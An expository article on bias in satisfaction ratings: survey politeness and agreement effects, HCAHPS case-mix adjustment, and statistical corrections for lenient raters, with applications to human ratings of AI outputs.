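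Satisfaction fell by 40% in Paraguay when interviewers asked patients at home some days after the visit, according to the World Bank article. A fall of that size would take a score of 90 out of 100 down to 54, a much bigger change than rewording produced in Nigeria. For the home interviews, Das and Sohnesen also interviewed people who had visited 64 of their facilities within the previous week. Both the place and the delay were different, so politeness may not explain the whole fall. By then, a patient might have found that the treatment had not worked, or her relief at being seen might have worn off. Interviewing some patients at home on the day of the visit would separate the effect of place from the effect of delay.

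Patients may answer an interviewer from outside the clinic less politely than they would a nurse, but they may also be less truthful. Weinreb found that people in Kenya admitted lying to interviewers from outside their community because they distrusted the strangers' motives.

### A choice between two identical videos

Asking people to choose between two options removes the effect of a habit of scoring everything highly, but not the effect of wanting to please the person who made one of them. For *"Yours is Better!"* (2012), Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed people in Bangalore the same 21-second music video on two identical smartphones. The interviewer said that one phone used her new video player, then asked which video looked better or whether they looked the same.

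The participants were male students at an elite scientific institute and male auto-rickshaw drivers, who earned $5 to $10 a day. One interviewer was an Indian woman who had grown up in the neighbourhood. The other was a white foreigner who had been in the city for about a month and needed a translator to talk to the drivers. Each row of the table covers 50 people.

| Participants and interviewer | Preferred the interviewer's video | Preferred the other | Saw no difference |
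|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, foreigner with translator | 35 | 7 | 8 |
| Drivers, local | 19 | 9 | 22 |
| Students, foreigner | 25 | 11 | 14 |
| Students, local | 24 | 14 | 12 |

Overall, 103 people preferred the interviewer's video and 41 preferred the other, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. Among drivers interviewed by the foreigner and her translator, the ratio was 5 to 1. When Dell and colleagues compared the two interviewers, they left out people who saw no difference between the videos, and they could not rule out chance as the reason the results differed. Including those people strengthens the evidence that the interviewer mattered. Of the 50 drivers in each group, 22 correctly told the local interviewer that the videos were "the same", but only 8 told the foreigner so.

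In a second experiment, one video was visibly worse, with a much lower resolution and half the frame rate. In some groups the interviewer claimed the worse video as hers, and in others she claimed neither.

| Participants | Whose video was the worse one | Preferred the worse video | Preferred the better one | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Nobody's | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| Drivers | Local interviewer's | 18 | 29 | 3 |
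| Drivers | Foreigner's, with translator | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| Students | Nobody's | 1 | 47 | 2 |
| Students | Foreigner's | 10 | 38 | 2 |

A developer who relied on the drivers' answers to the foreigner would have chosen the worse video, and a reward model trained on those answers would score it higher. In the baseline rows, where nobody claimed either video, nearly everyone who had a preference picked the better one. This suggests that developers should hide who made each option and which one is new.

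The evidence that the foreign interviewer increased the bias is weaker than the evidence for the bias itself. Among drivers shown the worse video, the difference between interviewers was only just larger than chance would normally produce. The study had one interviewer of each kind, and the foreign interviewer used a translator, so two people were waiting for the driver's answer instead of one. Dell and colleagues could not separate the effect of her status from the effect of the translator.

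It is also unclear whether people were being polite. One student praised the "better frame rate" of one of two identical videos, and from comments like this, Dell and colleagues conclude that participants seemed to believe what they said. If so, the interviewer's claim raised perceived quality, p, as overselling a language model did, and the word "new" gave participants a reason to expect something better. But another participant told the interviewer, "please don't be cross with me if it wasn't the right one", which sounds more like deference. A cash prize for picking the sharper video would help to separate these explanations, because it would give polite people a reason to be honest but would not change the answers of those who really thought the interviewer's video looked better.

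### Tests for agreement, politeness, fear and gratitude

Each mechanism calls for a different experiment. In all of them, the care that people are rating has to stay the same.

| Mechanism | What the researcher changes | Result if the mechanism matters |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The direction of the statement | People agree with both a statement and its opposite |
| Politeness | Who hears the answer | Opinions of staff become harsher in private, but factual answers stay the same |
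| Fear of losing access | Whether the service can identify and punish critics | Ratings fall, mainly among people with no other provider |
| Gratitude | Whether people answer before or after a good outcome | Ratings rise after the outcome, even in private |

Dunsch and colleagues ran the agreement test. The comparisons in Madagascar and Paraguay come close to the politeness test, but each also changed something else.

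Another way to avoid polite answers is to ask people what others think. *A Social Network Approach to the Estimation of Perceived Quality* did this at a specialist cancer hospital and estimated a dissatisfaction rate about 20 times as high as the one from direct questions. The direct rate was extremely low, so even the higher estimate was below those in other studies. The higher estimate is uncertain because people may not know what their acquaintances think of a hospital, and unhappy patients may talk about their care more than satisfied ones.

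#### New mothers in Nigeria

The evidence on fear and gratitude is weaker. *Measurement, determinants and outcomes of maternal care satisfaction in Nigeria* (Ope, Wasan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 studies. Of the 31 that gave a satisfaction rate, 20 reported a rate of 80% or higher. Most of the quantitative studies used interviewers, and only nine had women fill in the questionnaire themselves.

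Ope and colleagues suggest that women may want to please health workers, worry about their future care or feel so happy about a live birth that they overlook mistreatment. They did not test these explanations, and they could not pool results because the studies measured satisfaction too differently. High ratings of maternity care are also common in rich countries, so fear of losing scarce care is probably not the whole explanation.

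Gratitude is particularly hard to isolate. A study in Zambia found that satisfaction with care just after birth was related to the baby's condition, but good care can improve that condition, so the higher rating may be deserved. A better test would randomly assign women to rate their antenatal care either shortly before or shortly after the birth. The antenatal care would be over in both cases, so higher ratings after a healthy birth would suggest gratitude or relief.

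The answers still contain some information despite these biases. In a study of four countries, including Nigeria, women who had not suffered verbal abuse were 4.4 times as likely to recommend the facility as women who had.

#### Syrians with one place to go

*Psychometric and qualitative assessment of the Client Satisfaction Questionnaire-8 (CSQ-8)* (McGrath, El-Vecih and colleagues, 2026) studied 337 people using mental health services in north-west Syria. Interviewers phoned them within three weeks of a session and promised that neither the practitioner nor the service would learn that they had taken part. Satisfaction still averaged 27.5 on a scale from 8 to 32.

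People may still have been afraid despite that promise. The services had supplied the phone numbers, and people who had lived under an authoritarian government had reason to distrust assurances. McGrath and colleagues suggest that people may have feared losing care, but the study had no comparison group that received a different promise.

Their open-ended questions gave clearer evidence about two standard items, on returning to the service and recommending it. Of the 46 least satisfied people, 45 said they would return. Some valued being heard by a respectful counsellor, while others expected little more or had nowhere else to go. These answers could all be honest, with no reporting shift.

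Fear can lower a score as well as raise it, as happened with the item about recommending the service. Of the 41 people who would not recommend it, 34 gave the stigma of mental illness as their reason, and 32 of those were women. Many were attending in secret and feared that recommending the service would reveal this. Women scored 1.1 points lower than men on the full questionnaire, but a shorter version without this item showed no clear difference. A service that relied on the full questionnaire might therefore wrongly conclude that it was treating women worse.

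### Answering a machine

Someone who rates a chatbot with a thumbs up or down is not facing a nurse they might offend or an interviewer waiting for a reply, so politeness and fear should affect the rating less. None of these experiments compared answers given to a person with answers given to a program, so they cannot show how much less. Some courtesy seems to remain, since the Meta users who attached a heart to end a conversation warmly were being friendly to a program.

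Anonymous ratings may still be biased when people know whoever they are rating. In *Treatment needs and acknowledgement of illness*, psychiatric inpatients gave anonymous ratings, but the researchers thought that patients' acquaintance with the staff might still have biased the results. Patients who gave more neutral ratings also gave more negative ones, which the researchers took as a sign that "neutral" sometimes meant a mild complaint. A chatbot user with a mild complaint may give neither a thumbs up nor a thumbs down, and a developer who counts only those ratings would miss it.

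People can show agreement bias even when no one is listening, so a program that asks "Was this answer helpful?" could get too many yeses even from people who feel no need to be polite to it. Many of the people who compare answers for AI developers are also paid to do so. If they can tell which answer came from their employer's newest model, they have a reason to favour it that the rickshaw drivers did not have.

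## Hospital scores adjusted for who the patients are

Some groups of patients give more favourable answers than others, so a hospital's average rating depends partly on who its patients are. Case-mix adjustment is a statistical correction for this. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the main US public health insurance programmes, applies it to HCAHPS, a survey of people who have recently left hospital. CMS's *The HCAHPS Survey* (2024) explains that this 32-item questionnaire was the first national, standardized survey of hospital patients with public results.

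For each subject, CMS publishes the share of patients who chose the most favourable answer. That answer is "Always" for questions about how often nurses communicated well, and 9 or 10 out of 10 for the overall hospital rating.

### How CMS corrects a score

CMS first corrects for how patients took the survey. An official report, *Mode and Patient-mix Adjustment of the CAHPS® Hospital Survey (HCAHPS)* (2008), describes an experiment that randomly assigned 27,229 discharged patients at 45 hospitals to different survey methods, including mail and telephone. The share of patients answering "Always" about nurses was 4 points higher by telephone than by mail.

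People surveyed by telephone tend to pick the last option they hear, which in this survey is usually the most favourable. In *The Rationale for Case-Mix and Mode Adjustments to AHRQ's CAHPS Surveys*, Marc Elliott thinks this may raise telephone ratings more than politeness to the interviewer does. He notes that reversing the order of the options can reverse the difference between telephone ratings and those collected in other ways, which would not be expected if politeness were the cause.

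The second correction adjusts for patients' traits. Analysts run a regression that gives each hospital its own baseline and estimates how answers vary with those traits among patients at the same hospital. A comparison across the whole country would mix the effects of patients' traits with differences between hospitals. For example, if young people tended to use worse hospitals, it would make their low ratings seem to result from their age.

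The corrected score is

y′ = y − b₁(h₁ − m₁) − b₂(h₂ − m₂) − …

- y is the hospital's score after the correction for survey method.
- b is the slope for a trait, the average difference in answers that goes with one more unit of it among patients of the same hospital.
- h is the hospital's average for that trait.
- m is the national average.

The slopes in the next table come from CMS's *Patient-mix Coefficients for October 2026* (2026), which covers patients discharged in 2025. CMS prints them as corrections, with the opposite sign. Here a positive number means the patients named gave the most favourable answer more often, by that many percentage points.

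| Patients compared | Hospital rating | Nurses' communication | Explaining medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level more education (of 6) | −2.9 | −1.6 | −2.8 |
| One level worse self-rated health (of 5) | −5.1 | −3.4 | −3.2 |
| One level worse self-rated mental health (of 5) | −4.6 | −4.1 | −4.5 |
| Planned stay / other stays | +7.2 | +4.8 | +7.1 |
| Spanish at home / English | +13.3 | +1.3 | +2.5 |
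| Chinese at home / English | −1.0 | −5.4 | −3.6 |
| Aged 18–24 / 85 or over | −15.8 | −2.5 | +6.8 |
| Aged 45–54 / 85 or over | −5.9 | +3.0 | +11.5 |

The model also includes how quickly a patient replied compared with others at the hospital, and the combination of the patient's sex and type of care (medical, surgical or maternity). In 2018 CMS added the patient's mental health, and in 2025 it added whether the stay was planned.

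Suppose 70% of a hospital's patients rate it 9 or 10. Its patients overall are less educated and in worse health than average, and 30% speak Spanish at home, but they are otherwise typical.

| Trait | This hospital | National average | Slope | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish at home | 30% | 4.52% | +13.27 | −3.4 |
| Education (1 to 6) | 2.8 | 3.77 | −2.92 | −2.8 |
| Self-rated health (1 is excellent, 5 is poor) | 3.5 | 2.96 | −5.12 | +2.8 |

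CMS would publish 67% for this hospital. The correction for patients' poor health offsets much of the reduction for language and education. According to Marc Elliott, these corrections are small for most hospitals and occasionally large for those with very unusual patients. In his example, two hospitals score 64 for nurses' communication before the correction for planned stays. The correction lowers the score to 63 for the hospital where 49% of stays are planned and raises it to 65 for the one where 9% are.

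The survey method usually affects hospital scores more than the mix of patients does. In *Effects of Survey Mode, Patient Mix, and Nonresponse on CAHPS Hospital Survey Scores*, Elliott, Zaslavsky and Goldstein (2009) found that some differences between methods were equivalent to more than 30 percentile points in the hospital rankings.

### Which traits CMS leaves out

CMS adjusts hospital scores only for patient traits that the hospital cannot change. It does not adjust for staffing, although patients report better experiences where there are more staff. Marc Elliott explains that the survey should describe how good the experience was, so hospitals should keep the credit for hiring them. CMS also does not adjust for length of stay, because it may result from the care. It leaves out location and profit status because they describe the hospital, and adjusting for them would assume that quality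 never varies with them.

The adjustment also omits race and ethnicity, although they can predict ratings. O'Malley, Zaslavsky and colleagues studied 19,720 patients of 132 hospitals in *Case-mix Adjustment of the CAHPS Hospital Survey* (2005) and found that being non-Hispanic Black was among the most important traits for adjustment. Race was not among the eight traits that analysts considered for the official model. HCAHPS does include two questions about race and ethnicity, which support reports required by Congress, according to the National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet 0166*.

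A good argument for leaving race out of the adjustment is that a hospital may treat its Black and white patients differently, and correcting for race would remove evidence of that difference from its score. The same argument applies to language, which the model does adjust for.

### When a hospital treats two groups differently

The difference between two groups' ratings at the same hospital has two parts:

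slope = difference in leniency + difference in care

Case-mix adjustment is meant to remove only the first part, but it removes both.

Suppose one group receives care worth 8 and rates it 8. A deprived group receives care worth 6 but rates it 8.5 because it is lenient by 2.5 points. If hospitals that serve both groups treat them this unequally, the regression estimates a difference of 0.5 between their ratings. Subtracting 0.5 from the 8.5 of a hospital that serves only the deprived group gives 8, the same score as a hospital that serves only the first group. The adjusted scores therefore don't show the two-point difference in care.

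The table gives three scores for the hospital that serves only the deprived group, one for each set of assumptions. The hospital's care is worth 6 in every row. Scores use the first group as the standard; using the national average patient instead would shift both hospitals' scores equally.

| Deprived group's extra leniency | Its care in mixed hospitals, compared with the first group's | Slope | Raw score | Corrected score |
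|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Equal | +2.5 | 8.5 | 6 |
| 2.5 | 2 points worse | +0.5 | 8.5 | 8 |
| 0 | 2 points worse | −2 | 6 | 8 |

In the first row, the correction works perfectly. The deprived group's own hospital is poor, but mixed hospitals treat everyone alike, so the slope reflects only how leniently the group rates its care. This supports Marc Elliott's point that hospitals with underserved patients may still score low after good adjustment, and that those scores then reflect a real inequality.

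Even in the second row, the masking case, the corrected score is closer to the truth than the raw 8.5, which put the worse hospital ahead. In the third row, the deprived group reports worse care because it gets worse care, and the correction raises an accurate 6 to an 8.

Hospitals still have some reason to treat the deprived group better, because the correction removes only the average difference between groups. A hospital that treats this group better than other hospitals do still scores higher.

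#### Real differences inside the slopes

CMS's own figures suggest that its slopes reflect more than leniency. Patients aged 45 to 54 are less likely than those over 84 to give the hospital a top rating, which fits the idea that older people rate more generously. But the younger group is 11.5 points more likely to answer "Always" about staff explaining medicines. A general difference in generosity cannot explain both results. Perhaps staff explain medicines less clearly to very old patients, or these patients have more trouble hearing or remembering the explanation. If staff are at fault, the correction compensates hospitals with many old patients for a real failing.

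Chinese-speaking patients may be an example of the third row. They are 5.4 points less likely than English speakers to say that nurses always communicated well. A shortage of interpreters could cause this gap, in which case the correction would raise the scores of hospitals that serve many Chinese speakers without enough interpreters. A general reluctance to choose the top answer doesn't explain the gap well, since Chinese speakers are 7.6 points more likely than English speakers to choose the top answer for how restful the hospital was.

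Minority patients often report worse care. *Racial And Ethnic Disparities In Patient Experience Of Care* (Nguyen, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) analysed answers from 242,274 people in Medicaid managed care, which is public insurance for people with low incomes, provided through health plans. On four measures, Black enrollees scored their care 1.5 to 4.5 percentage points lower than white enrollees, Hispanic enrollees 1.6 to 3.9 points lower, and Asian American and Pacific Islander enrollees 9.0 to 17.4 points lower. Most of each gap was between members of the same plan. Adding race to a within-plan adjustment would therefore remove most of the gap, whatever caused it.

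Analysts in other countries do consider adjusting for a similar trait, country of birth. In a Norwegian study of 59,193 patients, *Case-mix adjustments of patient reported experience measures in general practice*, people born in Africa, Asia and South America reported worse experiences on every scale, particularly for access to care. Birth country was one of the two most influential adjusters for access scores. Immigrants may report worse access because they expect shorter waits or because they have more trouble getting an appointment, and the adjustment would be justified only in the first case.

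### The same visit rated by different groups

Weinick, Elliott and colleagues (2011) also used vignettes to compare ethnic groups in *Using Standardized Encounters to Understand Reported Racial/Ethnic Disparities in Patient Experiences*. They asked 567 white, African American and Latino adults what they expected of doctors and had them rate written vignettes and a video of a doctor with a patient. The groups had generally similar expectations and gave similar average answers to questions about the doctor's communication.

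Weinick and colleagues conclude that when these groups describe their own doctors' communication differently, the care probably differed. This counts against attributing minority patients' reports to expectations. But with 567 people in three groups, the study could have missed differences of a few points. The gaps Nguyen and colleagues found for Black and Hispanic enrollees were all below 5 points.

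Asian Americans did use the scale differently in another experiment. In *Less Use of Extreme Response Options by Asians to Standardized Care Scenarios* (2016), Mayer, Elliott and colleagues showed 575 Asian and 505 white adults five vignettes in which a doctor ranged from unresponsive to very responsive. Asian respondents rated the least responsive doctors higher than white respondents did and the most responsive one lower, so their ratings rose 15% less as the doctor became more responsive.

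The difference was much larger among people who had not attended college. *Use of Patient Experience Scales Differs by Education and Asian Race/Ethnicity* (Martino, Haas and Hays, 2023) reanalysed the same data and gives these results for how carefully the doctor listened, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Respondents' education | Asian minus white, worst doctor | Asian minus white, best doctor | Rise from worst to best, white | Rise from worst to best, Asian |
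|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | +16.7 | −10.1 | 64.6 | 37.8 |
| Some college or more | +4.3 | −5.0 | 65.9 | 56.7 |

Only about 40 of the Asian respondents had no college education, so the figures in the first row are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 16.7 runs from about 7 to 27. People could also give flatter ratings because they avoid the ends of the scale, read the vignettes less carefully, or see less difference between the doctors.

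Whatever causes the difference between groups, adding or subtracting a constant cannot correct it. Adding 10.1 points to the ratings of the less educated Asian group would match the white group's rating of the best doctor. But the Asian group already rated the worst doctor 16.7 points higher than the white group did, and the adjustment would widen that gap to about 27 points. Since most real ratings are near the top of the scale, a constant estimated from them would work for good hospitals but inflate the scores of bad ones.

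Mayer and colleagues suggest adjusting for Asian ethnicity or traits that go with it. *The association between Asian patient race/ethnicity and lower satisfaction scores* adds that if Asian patients' lower ratings come from how they answer surveys, rankings should allow for this, or providers with many Asian patients will look worse than they are. This is a fair argument, but the difference found with the vignettes probably does not explain the whole gap in real ratings. Asian respondents as a group rated the best doctor 4.7 points lower than white respondents did, compared with a gap of 9.0 to 17.4 points in the Medicaid study. The studies used different measures, so subtracting one figure from the other would not show how much worse the care was.

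### Asking how often as well as how good

Some HCAHPS questions ask patients to report what happened, such as how often staff did something, with answers from "Never" to "Always". Others ask for a judgement, such as the rating out of 10. Reports, such as Grace saying whether the nurse measured her blood pressure, should depend less on a patient's standards than judgements do.

CMS's slopes partly support this. Spanish speakers are 13.3 points more likely than English speakers to rate the hospital 9 or 10, but only 1.3 points more likely to answer "Always" about nurses. The difference between the youngest and oldest patients is 15.8 points on the hospital rating and 2.5 on the nurse questions. Spanish speakers are also 5 points less likely to give the hospital a rating in the lowest category, so a tendency to choose extreme answers cannot explain their high ratings. They seem to be more favourable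 overall, perhaps because they compare the hospital with worse ones.

Answers to questions that ask patients to report what happened still depend partly on patients' standards, because patients must decide, for example, what counts as a clear explanation. Education makes almost as much difference to answers about medicines as to the overall rating. Weinick and colleagues place more trust in specific questions than in overall ratings when comparing ethnic groups, though they call their evidence preliminary.

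The rating remains useful because patients can base it on anything that mattered to them, even if the questionnaire left it out. A hospital could improve on every reported item and still frighten its patients. If reports and ratings move in different directions, the hospital has reason to check whether it has missed something or its patients' standards have changed.

### Publishing scores for each group

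Groenewegen, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Case-mix adjustments for patient reported experience and outcome measures in primary care*, distinguish between comparing providers fairly and finding where they could improve. The case for adjustment is strong when the purpose is fair comparison. Without it, a hospital could raise its score by attracting older patients with planned operations, and might avoid sick or emergency patients, who tend to give low ratings. Hospitals have more incentive to select patients this way when their pay depends on the scores.

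For the second purpose, analysts can publish separate scores for each group. *Controlling for race/ethnicity*, a comparison of California health plans with national results, recommends both. It argues that group scores raise awareness of differences, whether those differences come from care or from how people answer. CMS's *Reporting of National Medicare Advantage Quality Scores by Race, Ethnicity, and Gender* (2019) describes a national report of this kind on private plans for Medicare members. Connecticut Public's *Patient satisfaction surveys fail to track how well hospitals treat people* (2022) reported that CMS did not post individual hospitals' HCAHPS results by race, ethnicity or language on its public website.

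Researchers who study inequality also adjust scores differently from HCAHPS, which removes differences in education from the start. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Health Care Experiences for Veterans* adjusted first for age, sex, health and the type of care. It added education, income and insurance only in the last model, because these may be part of how racial inequality arises.

Small samples make scores for patient groups unreliable at individual hospitals. In 2008, CMS recommended that each hospital collect at least 300 completed surveys a year. At the national average, about 14 of these would come from Spanish speakers. If 70% of them gave the top rating, the margin of error would be about 24 percentage points.

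Group scores can also mislead when one group rates more leniently than another. In the masking example, the deprived group's score would be 8.5 and the first group's 8, so readers might think the deprived group received better care. To correct for this, the hospital could ask both groups to rate the same vignette. If the deprived group rated it 2.5 points higher, subtracting that from 8.5 would give the correct score of 6, two points below the first group's. The vignette should describe care about as good as the hospital's own, because Martino and colleagues' results suggest that a group can rate bad care leniently and good care severely.

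## Statistical correction for lenient and severe raters

Case-mix adjustment corrects ratings for the groups that patients belong to. When one person gives many ratings, an analyst can instead estimate how lenient that person is. Film services, examiners and health researchers have each developed a way to do this.

### A term for each user

A service that recommends films has to predict how someone would rate a film she hasn't seen. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, start from a simple estimate of user u's rating of item i:

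b_ui = μ + b_u + b_i

- μ is the average of all ratings.
- b_u is the user term, which is positive for a lenient user and negative for a severe one.
- b_i is the item term, which is positive for a film that people generally rate above average.

Their example is Joe, a critical user who rates films 0.3 stars below average. If the overall average is 3.7 and *Titanic* is rated 0.5 stars above it, Joe's estimated rating of the film is 3.7 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 3.9. The full model adds a term for Joe's particular tastes.

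Koren (2009), in *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, describes his part in the winning entry to a contest to predict ratings on Netflix. One way to estimate the terms is to calculate the film terms first, then see how far each user's ratings lie from what μ and the film terms predict:

b_u = (sum of the user's deviations) / (10 + number of her ratings)

The 10 in the denominator pulls b_u toward zero when a user has rated few films. Someone who gives ten films one star more than predicted gets a b_u of 10/(10 + 10) = 0.5. With 90 such ratings, b_u would be 90/(10 + 90) = 0.9.

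Koren also let the terms change over time and let users differ in how widely they spread their ratings. He found that a user's leniency could change from one day to the next, perhaps because of mood or because several people shared an account. With these refinements, his predictions had a typical error of 0.9555 stars, although they used no information about who likes which kind of film. Netflix's own recommender at the time had a typical error of 0.9514 stars.

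Joe's leniency doesn't affect which film Netflix should show him, because it is the same for every film. But it matters to anyone who wants to know which users are getting good service.

### Two users with the same average

Suppose Grace always gets service worth 3 and is lenient by 4 points, while Ruth always gets service worth 7 and is not lenient. If each point of quality adds one point to a rating, both women always give a 7.

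| User | Quality received | Leniency | Average rating | Rating minus her own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | 3 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Ruth | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The raw ratings do not show the four-point difference in service, and subtracting each user's average does not recover it. The subtraction can even rank worse service above better service. If Grace's clinic provides a 4 on a good day, she rates it an 8, which is one point above her average. The corrected ratings would put that visit ahead of Ruth's usual 7.

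Koren's formula has the same problem if the two women use different services. Every rating is 7, so the overall average is 7 and all the user and service terms are zero. The formula correctly predicts 7 every time, so the analyst can't detect the problem from its accuracy.

The difficulty is that each rating r is a sum of quality q and leniency l. An analyst can add any number k to the leniency of everyone in Grace's town and subtract it from the quality of every service there:

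(q − k) + (l + k) = q + l

Every rating stays the same. With k = −4, Grace's clinic is worth 7 and she is not lenient at all. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a help page for software that analyses marks and ratings, describes the same problem in examinations. If two sets of judges and candidates do not overlap, infinitely many solutions fit equally well, and only comparisons within a set are valid. In Winsteps' *Subset reconnection*, a candidate called Betty has the highest score, but nobody can tell from the marks whether she was the most able or had lenient judges.

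An analyst can still pick a solution by making an assumption. Using raw scores assumes that all judges are equally severe, as Winsteps' *Subset detection = Yes* points out. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* suggests assuming that each set of candidates is equally able on average, which is reasonable if candidates were allocated to judges at random. Subtracting user averages similarly assumes that everyone gets equally good service on average, which is false by definition for a deprived group.

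### Services that both people have rated

The problem goes away if Grace and Ruth both rate the same service. Grace's rating is q + l_G and Ruth's is q + l_R, so the difference between them is

(q + l_G) − (q + l_R) = l_G − l_R

The quality of the shared service cancels out, so the analyst does not need to know it. If both visit a clinic worth 5, Grace gives it a 9 and Ruth gives it a 5, so Grace is 4 points more lenient. Subtracting 4 from Grace's usual rating of 7 gives 3, which is correctly 4 points below Ruth's 7.

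An analyst can also compare two raters through a chain of shared services. If Grace and a third patient have rated one clinic, and that patient and Ruth have rated another, the analyst can add the two differences in ratings to estimate how much more lenient Grace is than Ruth. But each link adds error. If the random error in a rating has a standard deviation of 1 point, the estimated difference in leniency has a standard deviation of 1.4 points when Grace and Ruth share one clinic directly, and 2 points with the chain. If they shared eight clinics directly, it would be 0.5 points.

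Examination boards can plan these links. *Judging Plans and Facets* describes a set of 1,152 essay ratings in which every judge, candidate and essay could be compared directly. Winsteps' *Subset connection demonstration* describes a plan that needs far fewer ratings. Each person writes three essays, and a different rater marks each one. The shared writers link the raters, provided that each writer's ability is the same in all three essays.

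Netflix's data contained plenty of unplanned links between users. They had rated only about 1% of the possible films, but many had rated the same popular ones. Patients have fewer services in common, and deprivation reduces the overlap further, because Grace may never have used a clinic that Ruth would use. People who move, such as the displaced patients from Khartoum, can link hospitals in two places, but only if their leniency stays the same, and their expectations may change after the move. A clinic that both women use is not a common item if it treats them differently. Case-mix adjustment can hide unequal care for the same reason.

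Even when everyone is linked, the analyst can find out who is more lenient than whom, but not whether the whole population is lenient. This is because adding a constant k to every person's leniency and subtracting it from every service's quality still changes no rating.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Subtracting a constant treats the step from "poor" to "fair" as equal to the step from "very good" to "excellent". It can also produce a score outside the scale. The many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre published in 1989, avoids both problems by estimating the probability of each answer. It extends a model by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch and is widely used where different judges mark different candidates. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* gives an equation that, for items sharing one scale, becomes

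log(P_nijk / P_nij(k−1)) = B_n − D_i − C_j − F_k

- P_nijk is the probability that judge j gives person n the score k on item i, and P_nij(k−1) is the probability of the score just below it.
- B_n is the person's ability. When people rate clinics, it is the clinic's quality.
- D_i is the difficulty of the item. Clinics may find it harder to score well on waiting times than on courtesy.
- C_j is the judge's severity, which is low for a lenient judge.
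- F_k is the step value, or how hard it is to get score k instead of the one below.

Suppose a clinic has quality 1, and the item difficulty and the step from "fair" to "good" are both 0. For a judge with severity 0, the log-odds of "good" over "fair" are 1, so when she gives one of those two answers, she picks "good" 73% of the time. The figure is 50% for a judge with severity 1 and 88% for a judge with severity −1.

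Links are necessary in this model for the same reason as before. If a set of clinics and its judges has no links to the others, adding a constant k to every B_n and C_j in that set leaves the differences between them unchanged, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the clinics are better or their judges are more lenient.

In its standard form, the model also gives each judge a single severity. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that judges may be harsher on some subjects than on others, and that their marking may drift or depend on what they have just marked. Ratings from someone whose expectations follow her recent experience would shift in the same way.

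### Human ratings of AI outputs

The easiest way to deal with severity is to have every rater score every item. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four people scored 148 submissions from teams that had worked with or without AI. The harshest rater's average score was 3.05 and the most generous rater's was 5.36. Because all four scored every submission, these differences cancelled out in comparisons between teams, and correcting for severity changed nothing. The raters also disagreed about which teams had done better, which correcting for severity can't fix. Their team scores correlated at only 0.35 to 0.55.

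Severity matters more when raters see different outputs. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied a many-facet Rasch model to ratings that OpenAI had collected. Fifteen trained raters had scored news article summaries on a scale of 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including people, language models trained in various ways, and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article.

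The language model with the highest average rating was T5, which had learned from example summaries. After Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish corrected for raters' severity and their tendency to stay in the middle of the scale, two models trained with human feedback scored higher than T5 and the human-written summaries. The researchers conclude that developers who rely on raw averages may choose the wrong system.

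The change in ranking is surprising, because most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they were given. A severe rater should therefore have lowered every system's average by a similar amount. The method may be partly responsible, because the researchers fitted the model separately to each system. They could not estimate a version that included all the systems at once. A separate fit measures a rater's severity only relative to the other people who scored that system, so the corrected scores of different systems may not be comparable unless the fits are linked in some other way. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe the work as a proof of concept.

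*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) also uses separate fits for human and language-model raters of summaries. This can identify the harsher raters within each group, but the severity values from the two fits are not on a common scale.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, put people and language models on the same scale. They used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness. The original scale was built around 70 of these comments, each with more than 200 annotations. Sachdeva and Boudol had language models rate the same 70 comments and fixed the comments' scores at the values from the human ratings, so any remaining overall difference was due to a model's severity.

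Across 33 models, more capable models tended to have a higher threshold for calling a comment hateful, with a correlation of 0.52 between capability and severity. But a single severity value per model was not enough, because ratings also depended on the order of the questions and the group that a comment targeted. The comments were written by people, but a developer could use the same design for chatbot replies by mixing a few dozen fixed replies into what each rater sees. Ordinary users mostly rate replies to their own questions, so they have few replies in common unless the developer adds some.

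### Vignettes as common items

An anchoring vignette is a common item that researchers can give to anyone, including people who have never used the same clinic. In 2004, King and colleagues proposed recoding each person's answer by its position relative to her own ratings of the vignettes. With one vignette, she can rate her visit as worse than the vignette, equal to it or better. With two vignettes that she rates differently, there are five possible positions.

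Here are the results for Grace and Ruth with a vignette worth 5:

| User | Rating of her own visit | Rating of the vignette | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | 7 | 9 | Worse than the vignette |
| Ruth | 7 | 5 | Better than the vignette |

This method uses only the order of a person's answers, so it also works for someone who keeps all her ratings near the middle of the scale. But the method loses detail. For example, if she calls both her own visit and the vignette "good", the researcher cannot tell which was better.

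To estimate quality as a number, a researcher needs at least two vignettes for a rater who differs from others in both the starting point of her ratings and how steeply they rise with quality. Suppose she rates a vignette worth 2 as a 4 and one worth 8 as a 7. Her ratings then rise from 3 at zero quality by 0.5 for each point of quality. If she gives her own clinic a 5.5, its estimated quality is (5.5 − 3) / 0.5 = 5. Dividing by 0.5 also doubles any random error in her rating.

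#### Two assumptions

Geldsetzer, Haakenstad and colleagues used vignettes to study health care in six countries and set out two assumptions behind the method. The first, response consistency, is that people judge the fictional patient's care by the same standards as their own. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands the vignette as describing the same level of care.

Response consistency fails if Grace is polite about her own nurse but not about a fictional one. Suppose low expectations add 1 point to both ratings, and politeness adds 3 more to the rating of her own visit. She still gives her own visit, worth 3, a 7, but rates the vignette worth 5 as a 6. The correction then ranks her visit above the vignette, although the visit was two points worse.

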